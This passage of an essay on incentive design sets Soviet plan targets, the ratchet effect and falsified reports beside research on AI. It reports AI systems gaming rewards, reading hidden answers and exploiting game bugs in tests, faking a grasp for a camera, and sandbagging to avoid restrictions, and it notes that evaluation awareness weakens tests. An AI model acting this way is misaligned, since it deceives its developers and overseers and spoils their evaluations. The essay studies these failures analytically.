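Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on the measured task raises the agent's personal cost of further effort on the unmeasured one, and C₂₂ is how quickly that cost rises as the agent does more of the unmeasured task. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, sometimes zero. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. So a measure that leaves out something important can still be worth paying for, provided that work on the measured task makes the unmeasured work easier.

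In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is best to pay a fixed wage to an employee who runs an asset without owning it. Fast-food chains seem to fit the model. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay, so they have no reason to sacrifice the restaurant's future to this month's sales. Soviet directors didn't own their plants either, but they had steep bonuses for output.

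Reinforcement learning can't copy the fixed wage, because an algorithm learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every attempt. Developers can instead train less against a score they doubt, or use two other remedies that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss. One is to restrict what the agent may do, which they recommend when performance is hard to measure. For an AI system, that could mean withholding files and tools it doesn't need. The other is to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different agents, such as one model that writes code and another that maintains it.

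### The same model with an AI as the agent

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this reasoning to AI and conclude that reward hacking is a permanent result of limited evaluation, whatever the training method. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, N in all.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than that, K.
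- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort, B.
- Once an agent can combine tools, the number of qualities grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

They then assume that the agent divides its effort as if each quality had an *effective weight*. Let *w* be a quality's true value to the designers, *r* its weight in the reward, and λ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designers' real aims. The effective weights are

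measured quality: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*
unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)*w*.

The agent needn't calculate consciously. Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation. Effort on each quality has diminishing returns. Under their Proposition 1, such an agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and it puts in less whenever the actual and ideal amounts are both above zero. The designers always get less value than the same budget could have produced.

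Suppose there are two qualities, each with a true weight of 1, and the amount of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent has a budget of 100 units of effort. The evaluation covers only the first quality, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are then 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for the first quality and 0.2 for the second, so the agent maximises √*e*₁ + 0.2√*e*₂. At the best split, the agent gains nothing by moving a little effort from one quality to the other, so √*e*₂ = 0.2√*e*₁, or *e*₂ = 0.04*e*₁. The agent spends about 96 units on the measured quality and 4 on the other.

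| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At λ = 0.5 the agent badly neglects the second quality, yet the designers lose only about 5 percent of the value, because the first bit of effort on anything is the most productive. At λ = 0.8 they lose 17 percent. If the budget then doubles to 200, perhaps because the agent has become more capable, the split stays at 96 to 4 and the value rises from 11.8 to 16.6. That is less than the 20 an ideal agent would produce with the new budget, but more than an ideal agent could have produced with the old one.

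In the steel economy of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, optimisation lowered people's utility from 4.24 to 3.16, leaving them worse off than if nothing had been done. This can't happen in the manager model, because the unmeasured quality starts at zero, so the agent can fail to create it but has none to destroy. The manager model therefore predicts neglect of whatever the designers don't measure, while a planner who can move resources away from it destroys it. The difference comes from what the agent has power over. A chatbot that drafts a careless answer has neglected something, but an agent that can edit a company's software might delete a feature to make a test pass. It would then be acting more like the planner, as does a pieceworker who ruins a shared machine.

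Wang and Huang also propose using the model in a way Soviet planners couldn't. Designers can often inspect a reward model, the program that scores outputs, and calculate how much its score changes with each quality. Dividing this effective weight by the true weight gives a *distortion index*, which is 1 for the measured quality in the example and 0.2 for the other. Wang and Huang suggest ranking qualities by this index before releasing a system. If raters tend to prefer pleasing answers to correct ones, for instance, the index would predict flattery. It covers only qualities that somebody has thought to list, and the designers must know how much they value each one.

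### Does limited evaluation make neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang intended their axioms to be ones that no alignment researcher could deny. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than the quality it measures, and does not restrict how the evaluation reduces quality to those fewer dimensions. But the formula for effective weights makes the much more specific assumption that the evaluation measures some qualities and does not measure the rest at all.

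The paper considers the objection that one holistic evaluator could judge the whole of an agent's work. It replies that such an evaluator still produces a single number, which an agent can follow in only one direction, so everything else about its work is uncontrolled. However, the designers' own objective in the paper's model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all N qualities. In the example, a score equal to the sum of the two qualities has one dimension, which satisfies the second axiom, and it gives both qualities an effective weight of 1. The agent splits its effort 50/50 and nothing is lost. The harm comes from wrong weights in the score and has little to do with how many numbers the evaluator produces.

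A holistic evaluator needn't be perfect to help. If it gives the second quality half the weight it deserves, the effective weights are 1 and 0.6, the split is about 74 to 26, and the value is 13.7. The loss falls from 17 percent to 3 percent. But the evaluator must be able to notice the second quality, and an expert may miss a subtle bug in a long program just as a simple test would. Wang and Huang's conclusion holds for qualities that no evaluator can detect, but they claim it more broadly.

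Random spot checks can also solve this problem. Suppose the designers can check only one quality of each piece of work but choose which one at random. Each quality then has an expected reward weight of 0.5 and an effective weight of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Because the weights are equal, the agent again splits its effort evenly, even though each evaluation is as limited as before. A Soviet ministry could in principle have done the same with the weight, durability and assortment of nails, if it had been able to measure all three and willing to withhold bonuses over any of them.

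### More tools, thinner evaluation

Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser, a database and a program for sending email. Each tool adds a quality, which is whether the agent uses it properly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent emails the right part of what it found in the database. With T tools, and a fraction α of pairs that interact, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities. Adding a tool is easy, but the more tools there already are, the more work it takes to check how the new one interacts with them. Wang and Huang show that if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities they cover falls towards zero.

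That much follows from the assumptions. They then claim, citing Proposition 1, that the distortion therefore exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage. But Proposition 1 establishes only that incomplete coverage causes some loss, not that less coverage always causes more. The table extends the earlier example to many equally valuable qualities, with λ still at 0.8, α at 0.2, and enough evaluation to cover one quality per tool.

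| Tools | Qualities | Share covered | Value lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 16% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 7% |

The loss rises and then falls. Each measured quality gets 25 times as much effort as each unmeasured one, but with 1,000 tools the measured qualities are so few that they take only a fifth of the agent's total effort. The agent spreads the rest evenly across the unmeasured qualities, as the designers would want. If λ were 1, the agent would put no effort into unmeasured qualities, and the loss with 1,000 tools would be about 90 percent. The danger of measuring only a few qualities therefore depends mostly on how the agent treats the others.

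Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools to see whether its work gets worse in respects that nobody evaluates. They leave this test for future research. Their explanation of why new tools cause trouble differs from the simpler one that a new tool may give the agent a new way to cheat.

### What AI agents have done with their targets

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers who built or studied them, 16 of them newly documented from first-hand accounts. Many are cases of reward hacking, and several look much like Soviet product choice. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it kept circling there, catching fire and crashing into other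 boats. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. In a 2021 competition on NetHack, a game about descending through a dungeon, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters for points.

Wang and Huang's model fits these agents if λ is 1. The researchers had trained the agents on the score alone, so the agents had no other reason to finish a race and abandoned the real task altogether. Language models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, but this doesn't guarantee that they will keep some of the designers' aims. In one of the cases, a team at OpenAI trained a language model for too long against a program that scored how positive a text was. The model steered every story it was given to continue towards a wedding party. It produced only what scored highest, much like the factory that made only boys' shoes.

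Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments, although they admit the boundary is fuzzy. A reward is flawed if it is given for the wrong thing. In a StarCraft II simulation, agents earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which grow back, so they let the enemies recover and damaged them again. An environment is flawed if the reward is reasonable but the agent can earn it in a way the designers didn't foresee. In other experiments with the same simulation but no rewards for damage, agents learned to run off the edge of the area they controlled. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought well enough that the rewards kept rising.

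Fixing one flaw often exposed another. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders ran away with a wall across an endless plain. After the researchers enclosed the plain, the hiders learned to push ramps out through its edges, and the seekers learned to ride on boxes. This resembles what happened at the nail factory after its quota changed from number to weight. The resemblance is closest when an AI exploits a flawed reward rather than a flaw in the simulated physics, since a Soviet director could exploit the wording of a plan but not the laws of physics.

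A case from the game Minecraft supports the part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory about complementary tasks. Through a glitch, an agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted it. The item was useless, so the agent never got as far as making a pickaxe. A version first trained on the opening minutes of human play didn't get stuck this way. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can reach the later rewards, which need real tools, the glitch is no longer worth using. The later rewards protect the quality that the early reward didn't measure. A Soviet machine-builder faced a similar check when its customer was another factory that couldn't meet its own plan with broken machines.

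Some other cases are closer to false reporting. A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object. A language model attached comments to simple programming puzzles that described the puzzles as requiring advanced skills, and a second model accepted the description. Wang and Huang conjecture that agents will do more to weaken their own evaluation as they become more capable.

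These are all anecdotes, which the collection includes because they surprised somebody. They show that agents can do such things but not how often they do, and most date from before 2025.

### How often models cheat, and what makes them do it

To measure how often models cheat, researchers need situations in which they can tell for certain whether a model has cheated. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 30 percent of runs on a set of AI research tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues cite that figure in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) and point out that such studies rely on people or other models to read through what the agent did. They instead planted opportunities to cheat. Their models play text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, and can access a simulated set of files. The files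 contain the answer, or the game's source code with a deliberate bug. In the two-player games, one file contains the opponent's private instructions and another lets the model insert text into what the opponent reads. A program records a hack whenever the model uses one of these.

Across 12 models and 21 games, the models hacked in 17.2 percent of trials on average, where each trial was three games in a row.

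| Planted opportunity | Average hack rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8%, 50% |
| Opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0%, 60% |
| Hidden answer | 12.7% | 0%, 56.3% |
| Text inserted for the opponent | 3.8% | 0%, 31.4% |

A model that cheated in one way often didn't cheat in another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer but exploited bugs in 28 percent of trials. Wang and Huang give each agent a single λ, which doesn't fit this pattern very well.

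Not every recorded hack is clearly cheating. The standard instructions mention the files and don't forbid reading them, and Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open one out of curiosity. But some models wrote out their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the Wordle program filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word, called this a critical exploit and decided to use it. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the same trick because it broke the rules, then began investigating where the program stored the word. When models kept their memory across a series of ten games, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

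Models cheated more when the games were harder. Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly, and hack rates rose for most models and games. When they hid the answer more deeply in the files, hack rates fell. One would expect the same pattern from a manager who compares the effort of meeting the plan honestly with the effort of getting round it. Harrison reports that Grossman and another specialist, Stephen Shenfield, suspected that Soviet managers made more false reports as plans became more ambitious, though neither could test it.

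Higher stakes had much less effect. Roth and colleagues told some models just to win, told others they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing or making mistakes, and told a third group that another model would replace them if they failed. Hack rates hardly changed, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under the greater pressure. Telling models to follow the rules, or forbidding hacks outright, reduced cheating in all five models in this experiment but didn't eliminate it.

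This result fits poorly with the comparison to a manager, as a calculation shows. Suppose an agent gains *b* by winning, wins honestly with probability *p*, is sure to win by cheating, and counts cheating as a loss of *c*. It cheats when the expected gain from cheating, (1 − *p*)*b*, is greater than *c*. With *b* = 100, *c* = 30 and *p* = 0.8, the gain is only 20, so it plays fair. A harder game that lowers *p* to 0.5 raises the gain to 50, and doubling the stakes raises it to 40, so either change should make it cheat. The models reacted to difficulty but not to stakes. Perhaps they weren't weighing up a prize, and a model that is stuck simply looks around more and finds the file.

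The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of stakes. Each model played 30 games at each level of pressure, and for a hack rate of one in three, the standard error is about nine percentage points. The threats may also have made cheating seem riskier, since they applied to mistakes as well as losing. More importantly, the models were only told about rewards. They had finished their training, and winning at Wordle brought them nothing, whereas the director could spend the 400 rubles.

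Training rewards are a closer counterpart to Berliner's bonus. A coding agent that is rewarded only when its program passes every test gets nothing for passing 99 percent of them, just as the director got no bonus for fulfilling 99 percent of the plan. Training one agent this way and an otherwise identical one with partial credit would show whether all-or-nothing rewards make reward hacking more common.

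## Targets that rise with performance, and the manager who hides capacity

A Soviet director who expected to stay in the job had to think about next year's target as well as this year's bonus. Planners knew less about a factory than its director did, so they used its latest output to judge what it could produce. If a steelworks with a target of 100,000 tons made 120,000, the planners learned that it had spare capacity and might ask for 110,000 the following year. A director who stopped at 101,000 tons would still earn the bonus while revealing much less of that capacity. The *ratchet effect* is this tendency for good performance to raise later targets, which gives the agent a reason to hold back. Unlike reward hacking, which inflates the score, it leads the agent to score lower than it honestly could.

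Weitzman points out in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that managers had reason to hide capacity both before and after they received a target. While planners were still deciding, managers argued that the factory could produce very little. Once they had the target, they avoided beating it by a conspicuous margin. Weitzman adds that a target set too high might tempt an enterprise to fail badly, because a bad miss cost the director no more of the bonus than a narrow one and strengthened the case for a lower target next time.

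Managers hoarded inputs too. A store of spare steel let a factory cope with a sudden rise in its target or a month without deliveries. In *Soviet Planning*, Kushnirsky draws on almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine to describe how managers built up such reserves on paper. Before 1965, the main measure of output included the value of unfinished goods. Managers understated these goods while planners were drawing up the plan and overstated them when reporting the results. In the decree that launched the 1965 reform, party and government leaders admitted that employees had no incentive to use reserves. Hoarding also leads to more hoarding, since steel kept in one factory's yard is missing from another's deliveries.

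### What an extra ton is worth

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treats the manager as weighing today's reward against harder targets in later periods. The simplest case needs only a little algebra. Suppose the manager earns *b* for each unit of output above the target, and the planner then moves the target by a fraction λ of the gap:

next target = target + λ × (output − target).

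Suppose also that the manager values a ruble one period from now at 1/(1 + *r*) rubles today.

The manager now makes one extra unit and goes back to the usual output afterwards. The extra unit earns *b* immediately. It raises the next target by λ, the one after that by λ(1 − λ), and the target *k* periods later by λ(1 − λ)ᵏ⁻¹, because the planner keeps moving the target part of the way back towards the usual output. Each unit added to a target costs the manager *b* in that period. The total cost in today's rubles is

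*b* × [λ/(1 + *r*) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + *r*)² + λ(1 − λ)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …] = *b*λ/(λ + *r*).

Subtracting this from *b* gives what the extra unit is really worth to the manager:

*b* − *b*λ/(λ + *r*) = *b*/(1 + λ/*r*).

If λ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1, the extra unit is worth one sixth of *b*. Suppose the bonus is 6 rubles a ton, and the manager would need 1 ruble to make up for the trouble of producing the first extra ton, 2 rubles for the second, and so on. A manager who ignored the future would make 6 extra tons, but one who looked ahead would make only 1, because each extra ton would be worth 1 ruble to that manager.

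If the manager didn't discount the future, the additions to later targets would sum to exactly one unit, and later bonuses would fall by as much as the extra ton had earned. The manager gains from the extra ton only by valuing a bonus now more than the same bonus later. A director who expected a transfer at the end of the year would keep the whole of *b*, because somebody else would inherit the higher target.

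Targets can rise after good results without giving managers a reason to hold back. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to study how firms set managers' targets. Targets did go up after good performance, but managers who had done well found the next target easier. This could happen if a target rose from 100 to 105 while the manager's capacity rose from 110 to 120. The paper therefore rejected the ratchet hypothesis for these managers. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible.

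Commitment also matters in theory. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* (Gerardi and Maestri) models a firm that can commit only to short-term contracts, and so demands more from a worker once it learns that the worker is highly productive. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial holding back in laboratory experiments, which competition in the labour market almost eliminated. Soviet directors had neither commitment nor competition to protect them, because planners changed targets even within a quarter and the state was the only large employer.

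### Paying for an honest forecast

In June 1930 workers at the Karl Marx plant in Leningrad proposed a *counterplan*, a promise to produce more than the state plan required. Counterplans became a regular part of Soviet production campaigns. But an enterprise that volunteered for more work also revealed its capacity, so it needed a reason to volunteer.

A reform that began in 1971 supplied a financial one. In Weitzman's description, the planners first gave an enterprise a tentative target and a tentative bonus fund. The enterprise then chose its own target, which amounted to a forecast of its output, and its planned bonus became

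planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (forecast − tentative target).

After production, the enterprise gained α for each unit above its forecast or lost γ for each unit below it. The scheme works if α is less than β and β is less than γ. The official guidelines required α to be at least 30 percent below β and γ to be at least 30 percent above β.

Take α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 3, with a tentative target of 80 and a tentative bonus of 50. A manager who is certain of producing 100 units has these choices:

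| Forecast | Planned bonus | Adjustment after production | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | +10 | 80 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 110 | 110 | −30 | 80 |

A manager who can produce 100 units loses money by forecasting 90, because the last 10 units earn 1 each instead of the 2 each they would have earned if forecast. Forecasting 110 also loses money, because the manager earns 2 for each of the 10 units that are never produced but is then charged 3 for each.

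Weitzman works out what managers should forecast when they are uncertain about output, as they usually are. Raising the forecast by one unit gains β − α if output turns out to be above it and loses γ − β if output falls short. The best forecast balances the expected gain against the expected loss, so the chance of meeting it is (γ − β)/(γ − α). If α, β and γ are 1, 2 and 3, this chance is one half, and the manager should forecast the median output. If the planners raise γ to 5, the chance becomes three quarters and the manager forecasts more cautiously. Planners might want that for steel or coal, where a shortfall at one plant stops production at many others. Weitzman recommends setting each coefficient in proportion to the economic value of the unit it applies to, whether promised, produced above the forecast or missing, but saw no sign that Soviet planners had analysed the question.

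The need to coordinate factories also explains why planners didn't drop targets and pay for output. A tractor plant has to know in advance how much steel is coming.

All of this assumes that the manager cares only about the current period. Suppose the planners raise the next tentative target by half the gap between this year's output and this year's tentative target, and the manager again discounts at 10 percent. Each unit the manager promises and delivers then earns 2 rubles now but costs 1.67 in later bonuses, a net gain of only 0.33. If each unit above 80 takes 1 ruble's worth of effort, the manager will forecast 80 and produce 80. The forecast is accurate, but the planners still don't know that the factory could have made 100.

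The problem gets worse if the planners base the next tentative target on the forecast. A manager who is going to produce 100 anyway gains 1 ruble now by raising the forecast from 90 to 91, but loses 1.67 rubles later. The scheme then even pays managers to forecast less than they intend to produce.

Weitzman recognised that the reform didn't remove the ratchet, but thought it made the problem much less acute, because planners were supposed to fix the targets and coefficients for five years. The formula supports this, since a five-year period makes *r* 0.61 and lets a manager who produces an extra unit every year keep 55 percent of the bonus instead of 17. But the improvement depended on planners leaving the numbers alone, and Weitzman notes that the rules had vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and that the authorities had previously adjusted incentive schemes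 to even out bonuses between enterprises.

That kind of adjustment is hard to avoid. Miller and Murrell argue in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations* that planners who want an efficient outcome have only one bonus function to choose from, and that it fixes each manager's earnings. If planners also care about how incomes are distributed, no optimal function exists. Weitzman called the reform a clever innovation but reserved judgement on how it would work in practice.

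### Growth with hidden slack and corruption

Soviet output grew quickly for several decades despite widespread corruption, although one might expect an economy to stagnate if every factory hid capacity. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) explains this growth with a model of a *plan-setter*, who orders output worth a certain number of rubles, and an *effort-setter*, the firm, which wants to fulfil the order with as little effort as possible.

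A firm ordered to produce 120 million rubles' worth of machines must make 120,000 of them at 1,000 rubles each, or only 100,000 if it can persuade the planners that a trivial modification justifies a price of 1,200. Making machines and persuading planners both take effort and have diminishing returns, so the firm does some of each. When the planners raise the order, they get more machines and more disguised inflation.

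Firms also charged customers more than the official price and used the cash to buy supplies that the plan hadn't provided, often from shops meant for households. Kim estimates from household budget surveys that such purchases made up 21 percent of retail sales of consumer goods between 1969 and 1990. Harrison and Kim call this corruption *loyal* if the manager uses the money to fulfill the plan, and *disloyal* if the manager keeps it. Loyal corruption gave a factory more inputs, so it could make more real goods and rely less on disguised price increases. Planners therefore had a reason to tolerate it, although it left less in the shops for households.

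How managers used corrupt income depended on how demanding the plan was. Under a tough plan, they needed the cash for materials and needed the cooperation of workers, who would know about any theft. Under an easier plan, they could meet the target and still have something left to take. In the mid-1970s the planners lowered their growth targets, partly in the hope that managers under less pressure would use resources better and accumulate fewer inventories. In Harrison and Kim's account, managers took more for themselves instead. Corruption had grown only modestly in the 1970s while economic growth fell sharply, so Harrison and Kim attribute the slowdown to easier plans, which also changed how managers used corrupt income.

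Some of the evidence fits. Between 1980 and 1989, as plans became easier, the share of clothing and footwear that went to enterprises in this way rose from 10.5 to 25.8 percent. The shares for cars and furniture, which a factory could use in production, fell slightly. But nobody can measure directly how demanding the plans were, so Harrison and Kim infer it from officials' stated intentions. They also test the model on nine branches of industry, using what they call "informed guesswork" about how easily customers could switch suppliers.

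Harrison and Kim find that higher targets get more work out of managers, whereas the ratchet makes them hold back. Both can be true because λ measures only how far a target responds to the manager's own output. If the planners raise every steelworks' target by 5 percent regardless of what each produced, no director can prevent the increase by producing less. But a uniform increase is too high for some works and too low for others. Planners who want to correct this have to look at individual results, which brings the ratchet back.

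### When an AI system would have a reason to hold back

Developers often give a model harder tasks once it can do the easy ones, but this differs from a ratchet when reinforcement learning uses separate episodes, because the algorithm judges each attempt by the reward earned in that attempt. If a coding model solves a problem and the developers set harder ones the next day, the earlier score doesn't change, so the training reinforces the full solution. The model is in the same position as the director who is about to be transferred. In Weitzman's formula, this is like an extremely large *r*, for which the extra unit is worth the whole of *b*.

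This changes if a single episode includes both the good result and the harder target. Suppose developers train an agent to run a simulated warehouse for a year, set each month's target from the previous month's shipments, and add up the reward over all twelve months. Training could then teach the agent to ship less in January, even if it has no concept of a target. The simulated workers in *The AI Economist* learned a similar strategy of moving income between tax periods.

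A model trained on separate episodes could also have a reason to hold back if its goal extended beyond the episode and it knew that its results would affect its later training or use. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) notes that regulators increasingly use capability thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny or restrictions, which a model could avoid by appearing less capable. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this from holding back effort on safety-critical work, such as looking for security flaws. The ratchet explains only the attempt to avoid restrictions. A model that did poor safety research because it didn't want the research to succeed would be more like a saboteur than a manager worried about next year's plan.

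### What tests of AI models have found

In the simplest tests, researchers tell a model that a good result will have a bad consequence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes one in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute said that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of any attempting it spontaneously.

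*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) tested 12 leading models with varying amounts of information about their supposed training, which they could find in files while answering test questions. Another model judged from the written reasoning whether each had underperformed to influence that training. It judged that they had in 23.3 percent of trials with the most information, 18.8 percent with less and 17.9 percent with the least. With 240 trials at each level, these differences could be due to chance. Such behaviour was rare when the researchers instead put minimal information directly in the instructions. Many models reasoned about the consequences of a high score and then answered as well as they could.

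Belief in the consequences had a much larger effect in *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026), which instructed the model Kimi K2.6 to pursue a hidden goal and gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. The model never underperformed on the plain questions. When a note said that evaluators would treat high scores as a sign of dangerous capabilities, it underperformed on 43 percent of them, but it often doubted the note and answered honestly. Training it on invented documents that made the note more believable raised the rate of underperformance to 96 percent. This matches the ratchet well, since a director who doesn't expect planners to raise the target after a good year has no reason to avoid one.

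The researchers also supplied the hidden goal here. They had first looked for models that would hide their aims from evaluators without such instructions, and found none among 13 models with publicly available parameters. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging. So there is fairly strong evidence that models can hold back for strategic reasons, but only weak evidence that they do so on their own initiative.

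Tests may be getting worse at settling the question, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded, which it must know for a ratchet to arise. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated much more often than an earlier OpenAI model did, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests somewhat useless.

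The economic remedies carry over poorly to tests for dangerous capabilities. A planner can weaken the ratchet by promising not to use this year's results against the manager, but a developer can't promise to ignore evidence that a model is dangerous, because the test is meant to find that evidence. Rewarding honest forecasts has the same weakness it had in the Soviet reform. A model rewarded for predicting its own score could plan to get half the answers wrong, predict 50 percent, and be exactly right.

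## Campbell's law and the falsified report

A director who hides spare capacity still reports what the factory made. Soviet managers could also report goods that didn't exist, known in Russian as *pripiski*. Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, suspected that any society that relied on numbers to make decisions would have a similar problem. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor.

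Social scientists now call this Campbell's law. Campbell presented it as two laws, said they held at least in the United States, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

### The number and the process

One of Campbell's examples shows the difference between the two laws. Some American authorities judged police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime. This makes the number wrong but needn't change how officers investigate burglaries. Plea bargaining did more damage because it let the clearance rate affect how long people spent in prison. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, which the police then counted as solved. Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell cites, believed many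 of these confessions were false.

Campbell also observed that people in Chicago trusted the census and suspected the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had long ignored the census. But he also said the American cost-of-living index seemed fairly immune to distortion, even though the government used it. So government use of a number doesn't seem to be enough to distort it. It probably also matters whether the people who gain from the number can change it.

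In Texarkana, an American school programme paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test score improved. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. A similar defence could be made for a reward-hacking AI model. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of what pupils know as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but lost that value once the score became the goal. He also mentioned rumours that other programmes gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, to make later gains look larger.

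Campbell had presented an early version of the paper in 1974 in Hungary, then a planned economy. To show that the problem might be universal, he cited David Granick's and Joseph Berliner's research on Soviet industrial targets. He wrote that value, weight and number of items had all been useful summaries of a factory's output until planners made them official goals. His examples, including the nail factory, are about factories making the wrong things. They support the law's claim about the process, but they are not evidence that managers corrupted the numbers themselves.

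That distinction also separates Campbell's law from Goodhart's. In the steel economy example, every reported ton of steel existed, but the planner still harmed people by maximising output. Goodhart's law covers that case because the measure stopped tracking what people wanted even though it was accurate. Campbell's law adds that people with a stake in a number will manipulate it by changing what gets recorded or who checks it. An accurate count would have exposed the false clearance rates, but it would not have prevented the harm in the steel economy.

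Campbell suggested several remedies:

- **Outside evaluators.** An outsider discovered the coaching in Texarkana, and a teachers' union acted as watchdog over a similar scheme in Seattle.
- **Several indicators at once**, all of which their users recognise as imperfect. Campbell notes that another critic of performance measures, V. F. Ridgway, doubted this would help.
- **Judging programmes and not people.** Administrators who think an evaluation threatens their careers can sabotage it.

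Soviet planners broke the last of these rules completely, because they used the same figures to set the manager's bonus, check the plan and prepare the next one.

### What managers added to their reports

In July 1946 the Soviet government issued a secret decree against *pripiski* and told the courts to stop being lenient. Harrison found the resulting court reports in the archives, along with the files of the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. The courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and 59 of them have summaries detailed enough to use. The party files contain 101 complaints of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962, and investigators substantiated 88 of them.

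The frauds were large. On average, managers had invented output worth 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations, where the median was about 16 percent. Only 10 trials and 29 investigations recorded a percentage. In the cases that recorded public losses, they averaged 124,000 rubles per trial and 1.7 million per investigation. An average public employee earned between 570 and 1,000 rubles a month at the time.

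Harrison sorts the 88 party cases into types. Some cases fit more than one type, so the numbers add up to more than 88.

| Type | How the manager appeared to meet the plan | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-insurance | Used workers, equipment or land hidden from the planners, which made productivity look higher | 5 |
| Co-insurance | Reported goods that were still unfinished, while the buyer agreed to wait | 21 |
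| Simple fraud | Reported goods that were substandard, unfinished or imaginary, with no intention of making up the difference | 15 |
| Joint venture | Arranged with the buyer to record sales of goods that didn't exist, or to sell the same goods twice | 23 |
| Unclassified | The file gives too little detail | 31 |

Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk is an example of co-insurance. On 31 August 1943 it reported that it had fulfilled the August plan, but it didn't do so until 15 September. The delay left it short of time, and at the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's tanks to build. The provincial party secretary told the director to finish them by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 percent fulfilment, and a few days later it won third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew they hadn't earned the prize and grumbled about it,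 which is probably how the fraud came to light.

This kind of fraud moved output from one month to another, but over a year the tanks did get built. Simple fraud left a permanent gap between reported and actual output. In December 1960 Chelyabinsk's city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof.

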